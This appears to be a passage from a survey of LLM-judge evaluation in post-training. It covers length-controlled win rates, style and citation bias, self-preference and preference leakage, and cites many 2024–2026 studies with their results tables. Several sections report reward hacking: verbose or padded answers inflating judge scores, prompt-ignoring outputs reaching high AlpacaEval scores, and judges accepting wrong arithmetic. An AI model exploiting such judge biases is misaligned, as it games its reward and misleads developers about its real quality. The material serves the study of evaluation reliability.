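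The clearest gains on checkable instructions come from a reward that doesn't depend on a judge alone. Weng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training*, fixed the criteria for each prompt before training began. GPT-5 wrote a rubric, and another model turned explicit constraints, such as a word limit, into small programs. During training a Qwen3.5 judge graded each answer against the rubric (s_r) and also gave it an overall grade (s_g), while the programs reported the share of constraints that the answer met (s_c). On prompts with such constraints, the reward was

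R = (s_r + s_c + αs_g) / (2 + α)

with each score between 0 and 1. With α at 1, the programs supply a third of the reward, and their share grows as α shrinks, which it did over the roughly 800 steps of training. Weng and colleagues trained four models and tested them on the program-checked IFEval and IFBench and on Arena-Hard.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | Arena-Hard v2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 57.1 → 69.2 | 13.4 → 21.3 | 2.7 → 4.1 |
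| Qwen3-4B | 83.4 → 86.5 | 29.4 → 35.9 | 14.7 → 22.0 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 83.5 → 89.8 | 50.8 → 57.3 | 28.3 → 47.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 85.4 → 87.5 | 35.9 → 39.3 | 30.6 → 38.5 |

After training, all four models improved on all three instruction-following tests, and most of the gains were several times larger than the variation between repeated evaluations. Their judged scores also rose on two writing benchmarks, Creative Writing v3 and WritingBench.

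The size of a model's gain on Arena-Hard, which is scored by an LLM judge, was a poor guide to the size of its gain on IFEval, which can be checked without one. The DeepSeek model improved most on IFEval, by 12.1 points, and least on Arena-Hard, by 1.4. GLM-4.7-Flash gained 19.5 points on Arena-Hard but only about half as much as the DeepSeek model on IFEval. Part of the contrast comes from the percentage scale, on which changes near 0 look small, and Arena-Hard also rewards programming and mathematics as well as following constraints. Still, choosing the model with the largest Arena-Hard gain would have missed the one that improved most at following explicit instructions.

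The programs in the reward check the same kinds of constraint as IFEval, so those gains can't all be attributed to the judge. Weng and colleagues report that the rubric, the overall grade and the programs each contributed something that the others didn't. The programs may also have limited the judge's influence, because an answer that the judge rated highly but that broke a word limit lost part of its reward. Each model also went through only one stretch of training with fixed criteria. DICE's win rate fell in its third round after two successful ones, so a good result after one stretch doesn't guarantee a good result after several.

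## Length and style: adjusting scores for features the judge likes

A developer who can't change the judge can still correct the score for a feature the judge is known to reward. The best-known correction is AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate. AlpacaEval originally did not adjust for length because its developers had found that human raters also liked longer answers. Length then raised scores on the leaderboard far more than it probably would have with human raters.

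### How the length-controlled win rate works

Dubois and colleagues wanted to know how often a model would have won if its answers had been as long as the baseline's. They fit a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. For model m, baseline b and prompt x,

logit P(m wins) = (θ_m − θ_b) + φ tanh(Δ_x / s) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x

The first term is the difference in general strength between the model and the baseline. In the length term, Δ_x is how much longer the model's answer is than the baseline's, s is the standard deviation of that difference across prompts, and φ is how strongly length affects the verdicts on this model. The hyperbolic tangent (tanh) levels off at 1 and −1, so each additional paragraph counts for less than the one before. In the prompt term, γ_x is how difficult the prompt is for the baseline, and the ψ coefficients let that difficulty affect each model differently.

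The adjusted score comes from deleting the length term, predicting the chance of winning on every prompt, and averaging:

length-controlled win rate = 100 × mean over x of logistic[(θ_m − θ_b) + (ψ_m − ψ_b)γ_x]

Suppose a model's post about Hawaii is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, and the length coefficient φ is 1.06. Length then adds 1.06 × tanh(1), or about 0.81, to the log odds of winning. If the other terms sum to −0.41, the regression predicts a 60% chance of winning with the length term and 40% without it.

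Dubois and colleagues tested how far a developer could raise the score through wording alone by asking the same models to be concise or to give as much detail as possible.

| Model | Raw win rate: concise, standard, detailed | Length-controlled: concise, standard, detailed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9, 50.0, 64.3 | 41.9, 50.0, 51.6 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2, 15.7, 24.4 | 18.2, 25.3, 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7, 18.3, 24.6 | 23.0, 23.7, 23.2 |

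The correction reduced the relative spread of the scores from 25% to 10% across all the models tested. It also reordered the leaderboard. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, which wrote short answers, rose 20 places, while a Mistral model trained on preference pairs, whose answers were more than twice as long, fell eight. Asking Claude 2.1 for detail could still raise its score by 5 points, either because the correction was incomplete or because the detailed answers were better.

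### How the correction differs from a DIF test

The regression looks much like the logistic regression used to test for DIF, with the θ terms as ability, γ_x as item difficulty, and length as the nuisance trait. But a DIF test holds ability constant and checks, prompt by prompt, whether the training round still makes a difference. The length-controlled win rate instead adjusts for length and treats the rest as ability. It has no term for the round, so it can't show which prompts have changed.

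It also uses a single weight φ for all prompts, whereas the judge's reward for length varied by prompt in the two-trait model. It therefore deducts the same amount from equally long answers, even on prompts where the judge gave no bonus for length.

A more serious problem arises when training makes every answer longer. The regression estimates φ by comparing prompts on which the model wrote relatively more with prompts on which it wrote relatively less. If every answer is between two and four standard deviations longer than the baseline's, tanh lies between 0.96 and 1.00. The length term is then almost constant, so the regression can hardly distinguish it from a higher θ_m. AlpacaEval's version also includes a mild penalty on large values of φ, which pushes the fit towards attributing the effect of length to θ_m.

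Dubois and colleagues added that penalty to stop a different abuse. When they cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and kept only the strong ones at full length, shortness appeared to explain the losses, so the regression without the penalty raised the win rate from a raw 3.7% to 25.9%. With the penalty, it was 12.2%. They also tried averaging the win rates for prompts with longer and shorter answers, which is closer to the Mantel–Haenszel method. That was even easier to exploit by cutting answers, because it depends on having enough answers of both kinds.

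### Three rounds with and without a length penalty

*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) tracked the average length of a model's answers on AlpacaEval 2.0, in characters, over several rounds of preference training. The starting model was OpenChat 3.5, which has 7 billion parameters. The first round used existing answers that GPT-4 had ranked. In later rounds, the current model wrote two answers to each prompt, and a reward model trained on GPT-4's rankings chose the better one. The paper compared training with a length penalty from the second round onwards to training without one.

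| Model | Raw win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 12.4% | 17.7% | 1,376 |
| Round 1 | 30.5% | 29.4% | 2,058 |
| Round 2, with penalty | 41.7% | 42.1% | 1,938 |
| Round 3, with penalty | 50.3% | 50.5% | 2,045 |
| Round 3, without penalty | 57.6% | 45.5% | about 5,600 |

The baseline, GPT-4 Turbo, averaged 2,049 characters. A developer who looked only at the raw win rate would have chosen the model trained without the penalty, whose answers were nearly three times as long, but length control reverses that choice. (The paper's text gives the unpenalized model's length-controlled rate as 12%, but its results list 45.5%, so 12 appears to be the gap between the two rates.) Liu and colleagues describe the extra text as meaningless repetition and overcomplicated reasoning. One of their examples, on why the moon is visible by day, wrongly states that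 a full moon is almost as luminous as the sun.

The penalty changes how much each pair of answers influences training. It adds 0.02 to the log odds in the training objective for every token by which the preferred answer is longer than the rejected one. At the start of a round, a pair whose preferred answer is 100 tokens longer therefore has about a seventh of the influence of one whose preferred answer is 100 tokens shorter. The model can still learn to write a longer answer, but it needs stronger evidence.

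The later rounds did less well on other benchmarks. The model scored 22.1% on Arena-Hard after a single round of ordinary preference training, but after three rounds it scored 18.1% without the penalty and 20.7% with it. Over the same rounds, AlpacaEval's length-controlled win rate rose by 16 points without the penalty and 21 with it. The MT-Bench score rose from 6.50 to 7.02 with the penalty but fell to 6.41 without it. The penalized model's accuracy on school arithmetic fell from 73.7% after the first round to 65.8% after the third. This may explain part of the Arena-Hard result, since that benchmark has a high share of mathematics and coding prompts. At least some of the rise in the length-controlled win rate was therefore specific to the kind of prompt AlpacaEval uses.

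### Do current judges still reward length?

AlpacaEval's judge dates from 2023. Norman, Rivera and Hughes tested 21 newer judges, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, in *Reliability without Validity* (2026) and found almost no relation between length and verdict. On MT-Bench's pairs of answers, the correlation between the difference in length and the verdict was below 0.011 for every judge. They warn that they used only one set of judging instructions and one measure of length. A correlation over naturally occurring pairs can also miss a preference, since a judge that favored length could still show a correlation of zero if the longer answers in the sample happened to be worse.

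Adding text to an answer and judging it again avoids this problem. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports a measured bias of 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, a very small judge, and about 0.13 for the much stronger MiniMax models when the added text was a fixed piece of harmless filler.

In *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?*, Xu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the more elaborate of two answers with equal content every time, but marked down obvious filler. This judge therefore rewards the appearance of substance, which character counts measure only roughly.

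The same team had fifteen judges compare 30 answers in which they controlled the number of true and false statements. They checked what share of the five best answers each judge's verdicts identified. Correcting for elaboration raised that share by 20 to 32 percentage points for five cheaper judges, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 found all five without correction, although they judged only one to three sets each. Developers who need millions of verdicts for training have a reason to use cheap judges, so the bias may still enter through the reward even when the benchmark uses a strong judge.

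### Padding or information?

Adjusting for length is easy to justify when the extra length is repetition, as it was in the third round of unpenalized training. But someone who asks how photosynthesis works may want the longer explanation. A model that covers more of the question will usually write more, so removing the effect of length also removes some of the credit for that coverage. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes users of the benchmark want to compare answers at equal length.

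Experiments can separate a bias toward length from a preference for more complete answers. *Judging the Judges* (2026) uses two sets of answer pairs. In one, the longer answer is padded with filler, and in the other, the shorter answer is missing some of its content. On the padded pairs, three judges favoured the longer version, Claude slightly favoured the shorter one and GPT-4o was nearly neutral. On the truncated pairs, every judge preferred the complete answer, with accuracies between 88% and 100%. The same judge's preference for longer answers can therefore be a bias on some prompts and correct on others.

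Xu and colleagues tested an adjustment for length and format on LLMBar, a test of LLM judges that includes pairs in which the worse answer is superficially attractive. In one group of these pairs, GPT-4o-mini chose the longer answer 40% of the time, although the longer answer was better in only 13% of them. The adjustment raised agreement with the human labels from 58% to 86%. On LLMBar's ordinary pairs, where the longer answer was better about half the time, agreement barely changed. The researchers fitted the adjustment using human labels, which a developer with only the judge's verdicts doesn't have.

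In SummEval, a collection of machine-written summaries with human ratings, people tended to rate longer summaries higher. Adjusting the judge's scores without human labels reduced the share of the best summaries that the judge identified in this dataset from 52% to 43%. In simulations, adjustment helped less as the correlation between length and quality grew, and it became harmful at a correlation between 0.22 and 0.60, depending on the setup.

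### Why the verdicts can't settle it

A developer can't tell from the verdicts alone whether a judge rewards padding or recognizes better long answers, because both can produce identical data. As in the two-trait model, the verdicts depend only on a sum, here θ + cx, where θ is the quality of a single answer, x is its length and c is the judge's reward for length. Xu and colleagues confirmed this on 48 sets of real verdicts. Their statistical model fitted equally well whatever value of c they chose, even with 26 times as many comparisons. When software does estimate c, the estimate comes from an assumption built into the method, usually that quality and length are unrelated.

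AlpacaEval's regression can estimate φ because it assumes each model has one general strength instead of a separate quality for every answer. If a model's answers are longer on some prompts because they contain more useful content, and the prompt term doesn't capture that difference, the regression counts their advantage as length bias.

Xu and colleagues propose writing the same content twice, once tersely and once elaborately. Both versions have the same θ, so if the judge consistently prefers one of them, the preference must come from style. With this design, the verdicts identified c, and more paired answers gave stronger evidence. An easier safeguard is to collect a few trusted comparisons and adjust the scores only if the adjusted scores agree with those comparisons at least as well as the raw scores do. With ten or more comparisons, this rule never allowed a harmful adjustment in their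 tests, but they used only 60 sets of answers, which can't rule out a failure rate of up to 6%.

### What an adjusted score may be claimed to show

A correction can remove the intended feature and still make the score worse. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (Weon and Kang, 2026) studies residualization, which predicts a score from surface features and subtracts the prediction. Weon and Kang first tested it on 353 programming problems, using unit tests to confirm which solutions worked. For each problem, they took a correct solution and a faulty one, each with and without added comments. A reward model preferred the uncommented correct solution to the commented faulty one only 50.7% of the time. Subtracting the effect of several format features raised this to 58.6% and hardly changed how strongly the model preferred correct code when both solutions had the same format.

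Correcting for length alone raised the reward model's bonus for explanatory text on correct code from 0.08 to 0.62. The model gave higher scores to programs with explanatory text at the top but lower scores to programs with a single bare comment line, so no single length variable could describe how added text affected the score. A developer who controls only for length could make the score depend more on another aspect of style.

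Without such controlled pairs, the results supported much weaker claims. In one test, Weon and Kang used an older scoring model to pick out the sentence that answered a question. When surface features pointed to the wrong sentence, adjustment raised the chance that a right sentence outscored a wrong one from 0.71 to 0.88. Over all cases, however, it lowered that chance from 0.93 to 0.84. The features they removed included words shared by the question and the sentence, which are often a sign of a good answer.

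They conclude that an adjusted score should appear beside the raw score as a diagnostic, with a note of how much accuracy the adjustment lost, and should never replace it. Removing the correlation with length doesn't by itself make a score more valid. Their experiments tested scores for single answers, not AlpacaEval's pairwise comparisons, but the same trade-off arises whenever length and quality are correlated. Current judges may also need less correction. Surface features accounted for only 3% of the variation in Claude Haiku 4.5's scores on one of their question-answering tests, against more than 30% for two older scorers.

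Telling the judge to ignore style has a similar drawback. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (Zhao, Wang and Chen, 2026) tested such instructions on answers that displayed citations and source labels. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5.5 chose an answer with citations over an equivalent one without them in 86% of pairs from one dataset. Added length alone didn't explain the preference, so a length correction would not have corrected it. Stricter instructions removed the bias, and the judges still recognized clearly wrong answers at least 93% of the time.

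But the judges also began to call ties between answers of different quality. Both answers in these pairs reached the right conclusion, but one left out a step in the reasoning, and in 91 of 100 pairs both human annotators preferred the complete one. A developer using such instructions could miss a real improvement between rounds. Using two calls to the judge avoided most of the loss. The first removed the citation display but kept a record of the reasoning and its gaps, and the second compared the results.

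### Changing the style or the substance

A good judge should change its verdict when an edit changes the substance, but not when it changes only the style. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) measures a judge's *invariance*, the share of style edits that leave its verdict unchanged, and its *sensitivity*, the share of substantive edits that change it. Invariance here describes one judge's response to edits, not the comparison of training rounds. A judge that always gave the same verdict would have perfect invariance and zero sensitivity, so neither number means much alone.

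The judges had to decide whether a scientific claim went further than its evidence. Substantive edits widened the claim, for example from one river basin to all basins, or made it more certain by deleting words such as "may". Style edits changed the format, tone or word order. Three people independently checked whether each edit changed the claim. To compare the seven judges fairly, the researchers asked each judge for grades and set its cut-off so that its invariance was at least 0.90.

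At those cut-offs, average invariance was 0.945 and average sensitivity was 0.319. The judges' verdicts almost always stayed the same when only the style changed, but they also stayed the same for about two-thirds of the changes of substance. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the highest sensitivity, at 0.561. Widening a claim changed the verdict 38% of the time, and making it more certain did so 26% of the time. The experiment covers one narrow kind of judgment, mostly with small or inexpensive judges, so the figures don't apply to instruction following in general. But they show that a judge can pass tests for style bias and still miss changes in the quality it is supposed to measure.

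Chen and colleagues also had to exclude their two kinds of length edit, because the annotators disagreed too often about whether the added words changed the claim. Some padding, such as "as is well known", added a new claim. Even after the team filtered out such phrases, one annotator treated most of the added descriptions as a change in meaning, while the other two rarely did. A formula based on length can't settle whether extra words are padding when careful readers disagree about it.

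JudgeBiasBench tests the opposite case, where style and substance conflict. Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, started from pairs of answers that people had rated. For the style biases, they added an attractive feature to the worse answer and removed it from the better one. They counted how many of a judge's correct verdicts became wrong. Among 18 judges from 2025 or earlier and 12 kinds of bias, length, position and attractive formatting were the most persistent problems. Extra length overturned 11% of correct verdicts by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 31% by o4-mini and 74% by Auto-J, a model trained specifically to judge.

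Training against these biases reduced the average share of overturned verdicts for a Qwen2.5-7B judge from 27% to 11%. But the judge was then more accurate on the edited pairs (77%) than on the originals (72%). It may have learned to penalize the features, since the embellished answers in its training data were the worse ones. A similar reversal occurred in RewardBench, another test of judges, which required the better answer to be no longer than the worse one. Chen and colleagues found that choosing the shorter answer is right in 59.7% of its pairs.

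Even a successful correction for length doesn't ensure that a score measures instruction following, because the judge may reward other features. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2025) reports that answers that ignore the prompt entirely reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0. In the self-play experiments on arithmetic, the wrong solutions that judges learned to accept weren't unusually long, so a length correction would have left most of the score inflation in place.

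## Judges that favour their own and related models' answers

A judge may also reward answers that resemble its own writing, and a length correction wouldn't remove that advantage. Self-preference is a judge's tendency to rate its own answers above equally good answers from other models. It can matter even when a developer trains a Llama model and tests it with a GPT judge, which never rates its own answers, because training can bring the model's writing closer to the judge's. A model that trains on answers the judge wrote copies their style directly. If the judge instead only picks the better of two answers, and tends to favour the one that looks more familiar, each round of training makes such answers more common.

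A model's score can rise even if the judge doesn't change. In the two-trait model, let η stand for how familiar an answer looks to the judge and c for how strongly the judge rewards familiarity. Suppose a model wins 40% of its comparisons before training, and each round of training adds 0.162 to its log odds of winning through familiarity alone. Its win rate then rises to 44%, 48%, 52%, 56% and 60% over five rounds. A developer who measured c before and after training would find the same value, because only η has grown.

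### Better answers or favoured answers?

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, fine-tuned language models and found a linear relation between how well a model recognized its own text and how strongly it preferred that text. In a separate test on news summaries, they swapped the labels naming each summary's source, and the preferences of GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 reversed on one of the datasets.

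A judge can also prefer its own answers because they are better. If GPT-4 picks its own answer over a much weaker model's in 90% of pairs, it may be right every time. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, therefore subtract an independent estimate of quality:

DBG score = w_J − w_gold

Here w_J is the share of prompts on which judge J prefers its own answer to another model's, and w_gold is the share on which a panel of three unrelated models prefers J's answer. On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-72B gave itself a win rate of 52.3% against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%. The panel's figure was 54.5%, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers, although comparing its figure with Llama's alone would suggest mild self-preference. In a check on 100 prompts, human annotators agreed with the panel on 74% of pairs, and the overall win rates were close, at 63% and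 66%.

By this measure, the smallest judges were the most biased. The DBG score was 41.7 points for Qwen2.5-0.5B and 2.1 for Qwen2.5-14B. However, a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones gets a high DBG score even if it has no self-preference. If its answers deserve to win 8% of the time and it guesses, it will pick them about 50% of the time, for a score of 42.

### Matching the judge's answers with equally weak ones

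To separate guessing from self-preference, Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, look at prompts on which the judge's own answer lost to a reference model's answer. For each one they find another model, K, whose answer also lost to the same reference, and they have the judge compare that answer with the reference too. The measure is the difference between the two results:

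excess = p_own − p_matched

p_own is the probability that the judge prefers its own answer to the reference answer, and p_matched is the probability that it prefers K's answer to the reference answer. If the judge guesses, both are about 0.5, so their difference is about zero. Roytburg and colleagues average the differences over prompts and use a paired t-test to check whether the average is above zero. For AlpacaEval, they reuse the answers and panel verdicts from the DBG study.

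| Judge | Probability given to its own losing answers | Excess over matched answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | −0.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1% | 6.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |

Qwen2.5-7B gave its own losing answers a probability of 37.6%, an excess of 4.9 points over the roughly 33% it gave other models' losing answers. Among the Qwen judges, the probability given to their own losing answers falls with size, because the smallest judges were guessing and the larger ones made fewer mistakes. The excess rises with size because the larger judges' mistakes favoured their own answers more.

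The matching is coarse, because two answers can lose to the same reference by very different margins. If Qwen2.5-32B tended to lose narrowly and its matches badly, part of its 11.9 points would come from better answers. Roytburg and colleagues found that judges' overall win rates correlated at 0.85 with those of their matches, which makes a large mismatch less likely but doesn't rule it out.

The paper attributes 89.6% of previously measured self-preference to judges' difficulty with hard comparisons. This figure is the average reduction in self-preference after controlling for that difficulty, across the 50 combinations of judge and dataset outside news summarization. The average includes reductions of more than 100%, where the excess self-preference turned negative, and for AlpacaEval alone it is 79%. The abstract can be read as saying that 89.6% remains after the control, but the introduction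 says the control removes that share, and the results support this.

On news summaries, the kind of text used in the 2024 study, the excess was between −18 and −23 points for GPT-4 and GPT-3.5. This doesn't establish that GPT-4 was biased against its own writing, because its matches included DeepSeek-V3 and a 405-billion-parameter Llama model, whose losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's.

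### Giving the same answer to different judges

Another control keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, used it to measure preference for a judge's model family, such as Qwen or Llama. With P(j, f) as the average support that judges of family j give to answers from family f, the preference is

lift_f = P(f, f) − mean over other families j of P(j, f)

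In one study, four families of open-weight models judged one another's answers to 194 prompts from MT-Bench, AlpacaEval and a third benchmark. No judge rated its own answers. The Qwen judge gave answers from other Qwen models an average support of 0.620, and the other three judges gave the same answers 0.544, a lift of 7.6 points. The lift ranged from 3.4 points for Llama to 8.4 for Gemma and averaged 6.7 across the four families. The median gap between neighbouring models in the top ten of an AlpacaEval leaderboard was 1.09 points, so an advantage of this size could easily change a ranking.

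Comparing a judge's support for its own family with its support for other families gives misleading results, because it counts differences in answer quality as bias. Qwen wrote the best answers of the four families and Yi the worst, so this comparison put Qwen's bias at 16.0 points and Yi's at −0.4, although both had a lift of 7.6.

Familiarity seems to explain much of the lift. Each judge assigned roughly twice the probability per token to text from its own family as to text from other families. When Awuni and colleagues added this difference to their regression, the family coefficient shrank by 61%. This fits the hypothesis, explored in *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri, 2024), that judges favour text they find easy to predict. However, the result is a correlation, and the judges were weak, reversing more than half of their verdicts when the order of the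 answers was swapped.

More recent judges show the same tendency. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues, 2026), eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answered 620 questions from practising doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers from best to worst without seeing which model had written each one. The main measure of bias is the average rank the other seven models gave an answer minus the rank its own model gave it. If the others rank an answer 4.5 on average and its own model ranks it second, the bias is 2.5 places.

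All eight judges favoured their own answers, by an average of 1.22 places, ranging from 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B to 2.94 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Revealing the models' names reduced this bias by only 0.09 places, so the judges were responding mainly to the text. Judges also ranked their family's answers 1.27 places higher than judges from other families did, but that figure includes each judge's own answers, so it can't establish a separate family effect.

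Self-preference also depended on whether the judge ranked or graded the answers. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but graded them 0.75 points lower on a five-point scale. A strict judge can grade every answer low and still rank its own first. The same model could therefore show self-preference on a benchmark that uses pairwise comparisons but not on one that compares its raw grades with other judges' grades.

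Comparing judges' scores for the same answer controls for answer quality, but not for legitimate differences between the judges' standards. GPT-5.6 Sol may score its own answers highly because they meet its standard for good medicine, and that standard may be right. Doctors had not finished reviewing the answers, so Ansari and colleagues could not say which judges' rankings were closest to expert opinion.

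### Self-preference when a program knows the answer

A program can remove the disagreement over standards. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, had twelve judges decide whether answers met the checkable instructions in IFEval, such as using no commas. For answers that failed an instruction, they calculated

ratio = false acceptance rate for the judge's own answers ÷ average false acceptance rate for unrelated models' answers

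A ratio of 1 means no self-preference. On simple, explicit instructions, eleven of the twelve judges had ratios above 1, but most only slightly, and Pombal and colleagues found a statistically significant excess for just two. Qwen3-235B had a ratio of 1.30, with a 95% interval from 1.11 to 1.48. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, but its interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53.

The effect was much larger in programming, where the judges had to decide whether code would pass hidden tests. GPT-5 was about 20 times as likely to accept its own failing code as unrelated models' failing code. It judged 97% of cases correctly, so this ratio compares small error rates. GPT-5's mistakes might also be harder to spot, so Pombal and colleagues grouped the code by how often all twelve judges got it wrong. The ratio was between 7 and 15 in three of the four groups and zero in the easiest.

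On HealthBench, whose medical criteria require more judgment, GPT-5 scored its own answers 4.6 points out of 100 higher than its general leniency would explain, and Gemma 3 4B scored its own 10.9 points higher. The reference was a majority vote of five other judges or members of a model family, not doctors. The Llama judges, however, were harsher on their own answers than on unrelated models'. In the IFEval tests, pairwise comparison produced more self-preference than checklists, and a vote among five model families reduced the bias but didn't remove it.

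### A blind test in which self-preference disappeared

In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had models judge choices of story ingredients instead of writing. Ten models each made 30 selections of 20 ingredients from a list of 200. The models then rated one another's selections on a seven-point scale without knowing which model had made them. The statistical analysis adjusted for the quality of each model's selections and the severity of each judge.

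Self-preference was 0.18 points with all ten judges, but 0.003 points (interval −0.05 to 0.06) without two judges that hardly distinguished between selections. Those two gave at least 81% of their ratings on two neighbouring scores. Excluding judges could have created this result, so Chae and colleagues also kept all ten and let the effect differ between them. The average was still not significant, but the judges varied a great deal, and the average can be near zero even if some judges favour their own selections and others penalize them.

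This result conflicts less with the other studies than it first appears to. A simple classifier could identify which of the ten models had made a selection 51% of the time, but every selection used the same prewritten sentences, so judges had no familiar writing style to favour. If self-preference comes mostly from style, it should disappear in this test. In the DBG study, rewriting the answers of two Llama models in a single style reduced the smaller model's bias from 18.7 to 7.2 points.

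Judges rated a selection 0.43 points higher when told it was their own rather than another model's, regardless of its actual source. Most benchmarks hide authorship, so this effect is a greater concern for training methods that tell a model it is grading its own work.

### Preference leakage

A judge can favour another model's answers if that model was trained on data from the judge or a related model. *Preference Leakage* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives this effect its name and treats it as a form of contamination in which the judge's preferences, rather than the test's questions, get into the training data. It can occur when the judge and the model that generated the training data are the same, when one was fine-tuned from the other or trained on its outputs, or when both belong to the same model family.

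In the main experiment, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts. Li and colleagues trained a separate copy of each student model, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 14B, on each set of answers. They used versions of the students without instruction training, to avoid leakage from other models. The three models that wrote the answers then judged the students against each other on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval 2.0.

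Let WR(i, j) be the win rate that judge j gives to the student of teacher i, and let A_i be the average of WR(i, i) and WR(i, j). The leakage score for two teachers is

PLS = ½ × [(WR(i, i) − A_i) / A_i + (WR(j, j) − A_j) / A_j]

Suppose GPT-4o picks its own student over Gemini's student 60% of the time, while Gemini picks GPT-4o's student only 40% of the time. Each judge then gives its own student a 60% win rate, which is 20% higher than that student's average of 50% across the two judges, so the score is 20%. Both judges see the same answers, so the students' quality can't explain why the judges' win rates differ.

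For Mistral, the score was 23.6% between GPT-4o and Gemini and 16.4% between Llama and Gemini, averaged over the two benchmarks. It was about zero between GPT-4o and Llama. The near-zero score doesn't prove that GPT-4o and Llama were unbiased, because the score detects only differences between judges. If both judges reward the same style, each may favour both students equally.

Li and colleagues then varied the connection between the judge and the training data, using the GPT-4o and Gemini pair with Mistral students.

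| Source of the student's training signal | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Answers by the judge | 28.7% | 18.4% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, same prompts | 17.8% | 20.7% |
| Answers by an earlier student of the judge, new prompts | 18.3% | 26.3% |
| Answers by a close relative of the judge | 10.1% | 7.6% |
| Answers by a more distant relative of the judge | 3.3% | 2.2% |
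| The judge's choices between pairs of answers | 7.7% | 2.7% |

The last row is closest to preference training on judged pairs. Its average of 5.2% is far below the 23.6% for copying the judge's answers, so a single stage of training on verdicts seems to transfer much less of the judge's style. When Li and colleagues mixed the judge's answers with other training data, leakage rose with the judge's share, and there was no clear safe threshold.

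The judges were mostly no better than chance at identifying their own students' answers. But a small classifier could tell the three students apart 82% of the time, so the answers did contain traces of their teachers. A judge can evidently favour a familiar style without being able to identify its source. Rewriting the answers to remove their style reduced the leakage between GPT-4o and Gemini from 17.5% to 9.0%.

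Human verdicts suggest that some of this favouritism leads to mistakes. On pairs that people had rated, GPT-4 wrongly chose a related student model, such as Vicuna, 17.8 percentage points more often than it wrongly rejected one. Adjusting the scores with a separate set of examples reduced this gap to 7.3 points, but giving the judge new instructions didn't help.

### From one generation to several rounds

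No published study appears to have measured self-preference after each of several training rounds. The growing bonus in this section's opening example is therefore a prediction, although there is evidence for its parts. Pombal and colleagues expect self-preference to speed up reward hacking, but leave its effect on training rewards to future work.

The leakage experiment with earlier students covers two generations. The bonus was 23.6% in the first generation. In the second, it was 19.3% with the same prompts and 22.3% with new ones, so it persisted but did not grow. This is only weak evidence against a growing bonus. The second student started again from the untrained Mistral model, and the judge didn't select among its answers during training, so nothing in the experiment pushed the student closer to the judge than its teacher had been.

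Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, did run two rounds of training on a judge's choices. The student, a Qwen2.5-7B model, wrote lists of numbers, and a second copy of the model, with a system prompt declaring a love of cats, judged them. For each prompt, the judge preferred the list whose probability rose most under the cat prompt. Training on these choices made the student more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal, and training on the reversed choices made it less likely. In some cases the effect grew in the second round. Verdicts alone can therefore pass on a trait unrelated to the visible content of the answers. But the judge and the student were copies of one model, and the study did not test whether a preference for familiar prose is passed on in the same way.

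The matched-answer baseline could track self-preference if each round's answers took the place of the judge's own. With p_t as the probability that the judge prefers the answer from round t to the reference answer, the measure would be

B_t = mean over prompts of (p_t − p_matched)

The average would cover prompts where an independent evaluator gives the round-t answer and K's answer the same result against the reference. If B_t rose across rounds with the same judge and reference, the judge would be giving the model a growing bonus that the quality of its answers didn't explain.

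The matched model K would have to improve along with the model under test. As a model's true win rate on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts rises from 40% to 60%, its losses fall from 483 prompts to 322, and those that remain are probably the hardest. A fixed, weaker K would lose on them by wider margins, so B_t would rise even if the judge favoured neither model. A better match would be a model trained in parallel from the same checkpoint and on the same prompts, but with rewards from people, a program or an unrelated judge. The comparison would also need to include prompts that both models win, because restricting it to losses would change the set of prompts every round.

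The independent evaluator can't be a language model that shares the judge's preferences, so human ratings or, where possible, programs would need to replace the panel of models used for AlpacaEval. Even then, B_t would measure only what is specific to one judge. If the parallel run used an unrelated judge and both models learned a trick that fools judges in general, such as the tidy but wrong arithmetic in Zhou's experiments, the trick would raise both terms and cancel out.

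## Contamination: benchmark prompts and similar data in training

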